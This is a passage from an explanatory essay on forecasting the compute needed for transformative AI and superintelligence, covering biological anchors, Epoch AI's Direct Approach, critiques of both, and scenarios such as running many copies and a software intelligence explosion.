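| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback about every 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
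| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback about every 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback about once a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | Higher | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000 because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge, such as what faces look like. Cotra calls the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

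The resulting 10²⁷ FLOP was cheap even in 2020, and Cotra reasoned that some company would already have bought that much compute if it were enough. She therefore ruled out any requirement below the 10²³ FLOP of AlphaStar, which cost about $1 million to train, and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. The short-horizon estimate lost about 10% of its probability, and the others hardly changed.

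For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the brain-sized F and a horizon of several years but reduces the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than every possible brain. Her main objection is that mice have genomes of about the same size. If this anchor were right, a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2.25 million to train, but researchers had tried to build such models and failed.

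The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system in the history of animals. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked Cotra's figure against the energy available. All the energy the Earth has received from the Sun would yield at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a whole human body. Cotra's figure is therefore probably too high by a factor of at least two to five, but that hardly matters on a scale that covers 13 orders of magnitude.

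Cotra acknowledges that the weights are partly intuition. She calls the long-horizon estimate the "naive default" because it assumes that researchers find no shortcuts, and she gave an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. The cumulative weight, starting from the anchor that requires the least compute, passes 50% at the medium-horizon estimate, so her median date depends most on a requirement of around 10³⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP.

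### Turning a requirement into a date

To get from a requirement to a date, divide the distance left by the speed of progress:

years left = (log₁₀ requirement − log₁₀ available compute) / orders of magnitude gained per year

Both amounts have to be in effective compute with the same reference year.

Progress in Cotra's model comes from cheaper chips, more spending and better algorithms. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 (documented in Hadshar's comparison of forecasts) and $100 billion by 2040, with spending doubling about every two years. She capped this spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP and the peak years of the Apollo programme cost about 3.6%. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year.

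To estimate how quickly algorithms improve, Cotra relied mainly on research by Hernandez and Brown, who measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, this compute had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a simple image test. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts her final figure at about 30% improvement a year.

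A simplified version of the calculation shows how these inputs combine. AlphaStar got about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If chips deliver twice as much per dollar every 2.5 years, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Five years of 30% improvement in algorithms makes that worth 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 2020 terms, which is 7.3 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon estimate. From then on, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, hardware by 1.32 and algorithms by 1.3. The product is 2.4, or 0.385 orders of magnitude a year, so

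years left = 7.3 / 0.385 ≈ 19

and the date is about 2044. Cotra's full model gives a later date because it includes the more expensive anchors and the 10% chance that none of them is enough. By Hadshar's account, it gave a probability of about 46% that enough compute would be available by 2050.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu object that biological anchors have too many adjustable inputs and produce estimates of the required compute that span more than 20 orders of magnitude. The anchors also make no predictions about intermediate milestones, so nobody can test them before human-level AI arrives. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, is based on the idea that if an expert can't distinguish a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be at least as competent as that person.

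The calculation starts from the Hoffmann scaling law, in which the loss L falls towards a floor E. If E is the unpredictability of human text itself, then the rest of the loss, d = L − E, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the way people write. It is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge would have about whether a person or the model wrote the text.

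Suppose such a judge starts at even odds, reads one token at a time and stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the judge needs roughly 2.2/d tokens. Allowing for the one verdict in ten that is wrong, the average is 1.76/d. Human judges miss most of the evidence and take longer by some "slowdown" factor s:

k ≈ 1.76 × s / d

Barnett and Besiroglu call k the model's k-performance. In chess, a k of 250 would mean that a grandmaster needed to watch 250 moves to tell the program's play from another grandmaster's. Few games last that long, so the program would probably be about as good as a grandmaster.

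The remaining steps are to choose the k that transformative AI needs, solve for d, and use the scaling law to find the compute that reduces d to that value. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test, since AI that could write them as well as scientists do would probably be transformative. The average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Epoch's staff estimated that the required k is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. Their median estimate for s was 53.

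With Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law, a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP has a d of about 0.14. An ideal judge would identify its writing after about 13 tokens, and a person would need about 700, or roughly a page. Raising the person's figure to 21,000 tokens means reducing d to 0.0044, which takes about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat this kind of figure as an upper bound, because a model whose work is indistinguishable from a human's must be competent, but a model could be competent without meeting that standard. A program can play superhuman Go in a style no person would use. Similarly, a model could be an excellent scientist and still have odd habits that identify it as a machine within a page, and training it to hide them would waste compute. Developers may also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than copying human writing.

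The bound is soft because it fails if the scaling law stops holding somewhere in the roughly ten orders of magnitude between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10³⁴. It is also not a central estimate, so Epoch AI adjusts it before forecasting a date, multiplying that gap, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. The choice of five sevenths is a judgement, and it lowers the requirement about 600-fold, to about 10³².

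The slowdown factor, s, is a bigger problem. Under this scaling law, d falls so slowly that a tenfold increase in k takes about three million times as much compute. Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for s are 9.84 and 290, and moving from the lower value to the higher one cuts the compute requirement by between nine and ten orders of magnitude. Epoch calls s perhaps the most subjective input and had no reliable data on it. A judge who is easier to fool also has a larger s, which lowers the compute requirement even though the model's science is no better, so the method only works if the judge would notice the mistakes that matter.

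Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure s. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for being quick and well calibrated. Researchers could then compare how much text the volunteers needed with how much an ideal judge would need. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggest using their method to calculate the compute required for games such as chess and Go, and comparing the results with the compute that programs actually needed. The method's main advantage over biological anchors is that it can be tested in these ways, but nobody had run the tests when it was published in 2023.

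The two methods' estimates are closer than they may seem. If algorithms improve threefold a year, Cotra's medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ in 2020 terms becomes about 10³³ in 2023 terms, ten times Epoch AI's central figure. This is only mildly reassuring, because a different choice of horizon or slowdown factor would have put the estimates many orders of magnitude apart.

### How much an error in the requirement matters

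Suppose Epoch AI's central figure of 10³² FLOP could be wrong by three orders of magnitude in either direction. (Its ranges for k and s allow even larger errors.) Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, equivalent to about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. That is about 4.3 orders of magnitude below the central figure. The table shows how long reaching these levels of compute would take from 2025 at two rates of growth in effective compute.

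| Orders of magnitude gained per year | Central wait | Effect of a thousandfold error | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8.7 years | ± 6 years | 2.7 to 14.7 years |
| 1 | 4.3 years | ± 3 years | 1.3 to 7.3 years |

Halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time it takes to reach the required amount. It also doubles the number of years by which an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast. A mistake about growth can therefore throw off the forecast date as much as a huge mistake about the requirement.

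The formula assumes steady growth, which won't continue forever. Epoch AI's own model slows spending growth as spending nears a capped share of world output, and it also caps algorithmic progress. These limits give the forecast a long tail. The median arrival date is 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance of no arrival before 2084. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 for an earlier version with different default inputs. Epoch says the dates only extend past trends and do not represent its authors' overall views.

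### Does the brain's compute tell us anything about a machine?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that forecasts based on biology never work, because brains and AI systems are built differently and use resources in different ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. He thought the brain's FLOP/s was no better a guide, because the compute a machine needs depends on what its designers know. They might need far less than a brain uses, or they might understand too little to succeed with any amount.

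According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, Yudkowsky also expected a change of method that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could capture. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could in 1920, but not because some quantity had crossed a threshold. And if today's methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find better ones. Yudkowsky therefore expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, whether or not it came from deep learning. In Alexander's paraphrase, he predicted that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another biological estimate that put AI 30 years away.

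Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be developed. In his fuller defence, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts that the model treats compute as the only real obstacle, which it probably isn't, and that nobody is likely to build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to become gradually broader, with better designs and more data. Unlike climate models, which are meant to include every major factor, Cotra's model leaves out several that everybody knows are important.

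Karnofsky therefore uses the model only to judge which dates are reasonable. On Cotra's projections, developers will be able to afford almost any training run she thought might be necessary by 2060, and they will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and puts the probability at 50%. By 2100 they could afford even a training run the size of the evolution anchor, and he raises the probability to two thirds. He thinks the probability of transformative AI by 2036 is at least 10%, and finds it hard to sympathise with anyone who puts it above 50%.

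This defence works better for the late dates than for the early ones. If plentiful compute lets even wasteful methods succeed, it is reasonable to expect that the wait won't be very long. But a high estimate for known methods can't rule out a new one that needs much less compute, as Yudkowsky argued. Karnofsky considered such a breakthrough possible but saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. The disagreement depends on how likely researchers are to find a much more efficient method, and evidence from brains and scaling laws can't settle that.

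### How the forecasts have held up

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that at the time of her original report she gave transformative AI a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, perhaps partly because of hardware. In remarks that Hadshar quotes, Cotra said that Nvidia's next chip offered two to three times as much compute per dollar as the one she had used, that large companies paid two to three times less than she had assumed, and that developers were keeping their chips busier. Together these make compute roughly ten times cheaper than in her original model.

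Experienced forecasters did worse on the same inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who had a strong record on shorter-term questions. Some questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the model's median date at about 2090, using the superforecasters' median answers and Cotra's own compute requirements.

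That figure reflects only the inputs, and the superforecasters' own timelines were even longer. Some of their answers were already out of date when they gave them. One team reported that many forecasters took chip prices from an old Wikipedia table, so they predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. Another team's median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $25 million, but Epoch AI put GPT-4's generation of runs at about $61 million in 2023. Hadshar found it striking that some of these forecasts were already inaccurate in 2023, even though the forecasters made them two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date.

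In a 2026 article, Alexander argues that a model that got much else right put human-level AI in the 2050s because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Most people in the debate now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In both models, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data gave 10.7-fold growth, combining a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute with a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms. When Crox put these numbers into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

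On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 comes from algorithms improving by 200% a year rather than 30%. Most of the rest comes from physical compute, including longer training runs, which Cotra had left out. The simplified calculation above supports Alexander's diagnosis. It predicts 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025, and Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Some of this accuracy must come from errors that cancelled out, since chips turned out cheaper than Cotra had assumed. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, to threefold a year, moves the calculation's date from 2044 to about 2032.

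Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress partly because she adjusted her source's figure downwards. In the source's image-classification data, the compute needed halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, more than twice the rate she used. Her adjustment caused about a third of the error and the image-classification data caused the rest. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she had warned that algorithmic progress was the component she had "spent the least time thinking about" of the model's main four.

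A few critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out, mostly as an aside to an argument about chip prices, that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn thought that algorithms would improve faster and that Cotra should have used probability distributions for such inputs instead of single values. He considered 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Alexander says Cotra's model gave today's median a less than 10% chance. The model would probably have given early dates a higher chance if it had allowed for a wide range of growth rates.

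Alexander is fairly generous to the anchors themselves. He notes that keeping only the medium-horizon estimate hardly changes the model's dates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He also thinks events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet are not transformative. Here he seems to be confusing the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can complete tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks, as the short-horizon anchor requires.

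Yudkowsky's defenders think Alexander is too easy on the report. They say Cotra should have realized that the calculation behind the evolution anchor had nothing to do with how intelligence arose, since nematodes dominate it. They think averaging it with other estimates only hid the problem. They compare this to an economist predicting moderate growth by averaging the Second Coming with an alien invasion, a forecast nobody would trust just because the extremes cancelled out. They also argue that the change of method Yudkowsky expected has happened. Since 2024, developers have made models much better by letting them reason for longer before answering, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

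Alexander accepts that this change was real but thinks it was too small to explain a twenty-year error. It also has limits, since each additional step of reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, and at some point hiring a person is cheaper. On the evidence so far, growth rates explain most of the error without any change of method. But Yudkowsky got the direction right by arguing that AI would arrive sooner whether or not deep learning was enough. His argument didn't depend on estimating any of Cotra's inputs.

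Events have tested the growth rates much more than the compute requirements. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training run used the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet the world economy is growing by far less than 30% a year, so the 5% Cotra gave that anchor now looks too high. The run was still a hundred times below the short-horizon estimate. If this adjusted compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon estimate around 2027 and the medium-horizon one around the end of 2030.

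## How much more compute would superintelligence need?

The estimates so far are for human-level AI, or for AI that transforms the economy. Researchers disagree about how much more compute superintelligence would need. It could take a million times more training compute, a data centre big enough to run tens of thousands of copies of a human-level system, or no extra hardware at all.

How much more compute superintelligence would need depends partly on how it is defined. A system as good as a human expert at everything would exceed DeepMind's definition of AGI but fall short of its definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming large groups of experts. Genewein and colleagues considered but did not adopt a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence would do as well alone as with help from a large group of people.

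They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and developers could follow several at once. Each has different implications for compute.

| Route | What happens | Implication for compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | Developers train larger models on more data | The requirement rises above the human-level one by an unknown factor |
| New paradigm | Researchers find a different kind of AI | Estimates based on current methods no longer apply |
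| Groups of agents | Many human-level systems work together | Developers need enough hardware to run the copies, but no larger training run |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems do the research that improves AI | Hardware could stay the same, unless the research itself needs more |

### Training a larger model

One way to guess how much more compute superintelligence would need than human-level AI is to look at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that OpenAI used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, a 2019 model whose answers barely made sense. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence is equally large, Epoch AI's central estimate of 10³² FLOP for transformative AI implies 10³⁷ to 10³⁸ FLOP for superintelligence, with both figures assuming 2023 algorithms.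 If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers would reach superintelligence five or six years after transformative AI. This is only an illustration, because there is no particular reason why the two steps should be the same size.

Differences between people suggest that a much smaller increase in compute would be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers vary only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If the same is true of machines, slightly more compute might greatly improve their ability. Their main evidence is citation counts, which probably exaggerate the gap because famous work attracts more citations.

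More compute may also stop helping. Genewein and colleagues explain that AI systems learn efficiently because their designs and training data favour some solutions over others. These biases save a great deal of searching, but they can also rule out solutions that a more capable system would need, and extra compute can't remove that limit. Letting a current model reason for longer improves its performance, but the gains level off fairly quickly. They conclude that making a single system superintelligent will probably take new ideas as well as more compute.

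### Why the theoretical limit gives no figure

Another approach is to start from the most intelligent system possible and work down. The theory of Universal AI describes such a system. It scores an agent π by its average performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all these tasks, μ. V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simpler tasks count more. The agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, treats every such program as a hypothesis about the world. It gives more weight to hypotheses that fit what it has observed, then chooses the action with the best expected result.

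No finite amount of compute would be enough to run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general method for determining which of them will ever finish.

Computable approximations exist, but the simplest ones need impractical amounts of compute. They try every program up to a given length, and each extra bit of length doubles the compute needed. There are about 2⁸⁸ programs of up to 87 bits, roughly the length of eleven characters of text. Spending one FLOP on each would take most of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4.

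A system can be far better than people without being anywhere near optimal, so this doesn't show that superintelligence is out of reach. A computer would have to search more positions than any machine ever could to play provably perfect chess, but ordinary programs beat every human player by using good rules of thumb. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation is and how much compute it needs by finding it and running it. The theory describes optimal performance but doesn't specify how close to it a superintelligence would be.

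### Running many copies

Once a developer has trained a human-level system, the hardware used to train it can run many copies in parallel. Together, these copies might outperform any human organisation, even if no single copy is smarter than a person.

Grok 4 gives a sense of the numbers. If its training run took 100 days (an assumption), the hardware delivered an average of

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP / 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

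At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is enough for about 58,000 human-level systems. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Copies the same hardware could run |
| --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 5.8 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 580,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 58,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5,800 |
| 10¹⁷ | 580 |

Under DeepMind's definition, a superintelligence would have to do in about one year what, for example, 30,000 experts do in ten, which is 300,000 years of expert work. An expert works perhaps 2,000 hours a year and a computer can run for all 8,760, so about 68,000 copies could supply the same number of hours. With the central brain estimate, Grok 4's training hardware falls just short of running that many copies. With the lowest estimate it is about 85 times larger than necessary, and with the highest it is nearly 120 times too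 small.

All this assumes software that is as capable as a brain and needs no more computation than one. Nobody has such software. For existing models, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the hardware needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second. This number grows with the size of the training run because the best model size grows only as the square root of training compute. A cluster 100 times as large trains a model ten times as large and can run ten times as many copies of it.

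Developers can already run copies on this scale, but the copies don't form a superintelligence because the individual models are not yet human-level in every area. The first models to reach that level may be very slow. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that a model needs thousands of seconds of reasoning to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

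That shortage might not last long. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that developers could multiply the number of copies they run at a fixed level of ability by 25 each year, because models become about ten times cheaper to run and the hardware for running them grows about 2.5-fold. Starting from 58,000, the copies would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about a year and a half. The tenfold figure comes from prices, which also fall when chips improve or sellers cut their margins. If better algorithms make models only three times cheaper to run each year, the copies would take about two and a half years to outnumber human researchers.

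Whether a large group of human-level systems would be superintelligent is a harder question. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, won a game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the world team, and tens of thousands of people analysed the position and voted. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that a gain in ability can be worth more than a huge gain in numbers.

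A group of AI systems would have advantages that Kasparov's opponents lacked. Copies can share everything they have learned, and a single AI manager could talk to every worker at once, so a large organisation might need few layers of management. Research is also easier to divide than a chess game. But Genewein and colleagues note that human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and it is unclear how much identical copies would gain from working together. At present, groups of AI agents seem to benefit mostly from doing more work in parallel.

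Every copy might also get stuck in the same place. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that models trained on human writing can only recombine concepts people already have. They think a current model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity. If models are limited in this way, adding copies would speed up work within existing science but might not produce new fundamental ideas. Even so, Genewein and colleagues think a sufficiently large and fast group of copies could go far beyond human-level AI.

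The calculation gives a reasonable idea of how much work a data centre could do with human-level software, but it doesn't show that this work would amount to superintelligence. That probably depends on the task.

### Better software on the same hardware

The copies could also work on AI research. If they find better algorithms, the same chips can run more copies or smarter ones, which can then find further improvements. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion if it makes progress keep accelerating without additional hardware.

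They explain the idea with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers researchers know enough to double the system's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Improvements get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

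Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though in reality it would run into physical limits first.

The difference comes down to whether the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. For software to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers do the work, so

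time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

Doublings get shorter if r is greater than 1 and longer if it is less than 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Next three doublings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 41, 55 and 74 days | About 30-fold improvement in ten months, then slower |
| 1 | 30, 30 and 30 days | About 4,000-fold improvement in a year |
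| 3 | 19, 12 and 8 days | No limit in the model after about 80 days |

Even the slow case matters for anyone watching compute, because a 30-fold improvement in software is roughly equivalent to having 30 times as many chips, but the chip count would not change. With r above 1, a developer could go from human-level AI to superintelligence on the hardware it already had. Eth and Davidson warn that compute figures would then quickly become outdated, and that governments would have to monitor companies' research and their most capable internal systems instead.

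Eth and Davidson draw their evidence for r from past research. In image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, its central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to between about 1 and 4 because the estimates leave out some improvements, such as better ways of using a finished model.

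However, computers were getting faster while all of this research took place, so some of the progress may have come from better hardware. Eth and Davidson lower their range for r to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is held constant. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if AI has fully automated AI research and people don't intervene. That much uncertainty seems reasonable, since the range for r extends well to either side of 1.

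### Would the research need more compute?

The main objection is that AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. If a company had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as much compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. This suggests that experiments matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how well researchers would manage with fewer of them.

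Eth and Davidson think AI researchers might manage fairly well with limited compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth as much compute. With so many AI researchers available, a company could plan every experiment carefully, stop it as soon as the answer was clear and analyse the results in depth.

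These savings may not be enough. As models become more capable, researchers may learn less about the best ones from experiments on very small ones. Each new generation of hardware has also let researchers try methods that were impractical before. If hardware stayed fixed, those opportunities would stop appearing, and good ideas could become harder to find much faster than they have so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

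Training time is a second obstacle, because frontier training runs take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it, since developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also improve the model, so progress would accelerate less.

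Progress could also stall if AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each use half the compute in training, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The other step still needs as much as before, so training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the remaining step.

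### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and his co-authors also try to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

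Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The return to research plays much the same role as Eth and Davidson's r. The second factor accounts for AI still doing only part of the work, so the condition can fail today even if r is well above 1.

They apply this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI reportedly speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for gains of 15%. They describe the calculation as rough and say the effect has been growing, so they don't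 rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam relies heavily on evidence that AI systems still need frequent human help with real research, even though they do well on benchmarks. He expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

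Both estimates suggest that compute and human researchers still matter today, but they differ on how much warning there might be. A gap of 1.7 could close after a few more generations of models, while a gap of five to ten leaves more time, unless full automation suddenly strengthens the loop. Neither number is precise enough to settle this, since AI companies haven't published much of the necessary data, including how much compute they use to run AI for their own research.

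A self-sustaining loop might also produce something narrower than superintelligence. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in these areas could be enough to speed up the search for better algorithms, even without similar progress in other fields. Naam says AI is already superhuman at some games and is becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics, but he doesn't expect this to bring superhuman judgement everywhere else. A system with such narrow abilities would not meet Bostrom's or DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

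In practice, hardware wouldn't stay fixed, because more capable AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips. This makes rapid progress more likely than the fixed-hardware model implies. Outsiders might also see compute rising as AI improves, although data centres take longer to build than software.

### Superintelligence on modest hardware

Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, think superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Yudkowsky thinks this because he believes the compute a machine needs depends on what its designers know. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to come from a new approach that learns more like the brain does, and to need far less compute than people would expect based on language models.

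The brain is the best evidence for this view, because it shows that human-level intelligence doesn't require a data centre. Microsoft trained its model on 8,000 Nvidia processors. A thousand of them, running at 30% of their peak speed, could perform in 15 days the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra attributed to a brain's first 32 years. They could then run about 750 copies of the resulting system at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or fewer copies at higher speed.

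MacAskill and Moorhouse, who don't go as far as Yudkowsky or Byrnes, estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. They assume that a human-level model would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train and divide that by Cotra's 10²⁴ FLOP for a person, so their estimate depends on a guess about a model that doesn't exist yet. They also doubt that the brain is close to the limit of learning efficiency, because by the standards of language models, a brain of human size should learn from about 10,000 times more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

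The brain shows only how much hardware is enough for human-level intelligence, and superintelligence may need more. This is a stronger reason to doubt that superintelligence could run on a single computer than to think it would need more compute than many organisations have. If one chip could run a human-level system, a few thousand chips could run enough of them to staff a company, and many organisations own that many chips.

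A stronger reply is that finding an algorithm can take far more compute than running it. Evolution needed an enormous number of animals to produce the human brain, and Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute. On this view, a superintelligence might eventually run on modest hardware, but the first one would come from a developer with a lot of it. Yudkowsky and Byrnes could answer that people can understand how the brain learns without repeating evolution's search. Nobody has done so yet, and there is no good way to predict when it will happen.

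Past algorithmic progress also gives less reason to expect superintelligence on small computers than on large ones, because most of the benefit has gone to developers who already had a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduced the compute needed for pre-training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 at small ones. Over ten years, that is a factor of about 9,500 for the largest models and 58 for small ones. But these figures describe the kinds of model that developers build now, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind.

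## How closely does ability follow training compute?

Estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI or superintelligence depend on models becoming more capable as developers train them with more compute, which they do on average. Compute predicts ability very well when developers change only the size of a training run, but across all models it explains only about a third of the differences in test scores. Since late 2024, developers have also found ways to make models much more capable with little additional training compute.

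More compute lowers a model's loss, and a model with lower loss tends to do better at useful tasks. Scaling laws describe the effect of compute on loss well, at least over the range developers have tested, but the effect of loss on ability is much less regular.

### Why a smooth fall in loss can bring sudden abilities

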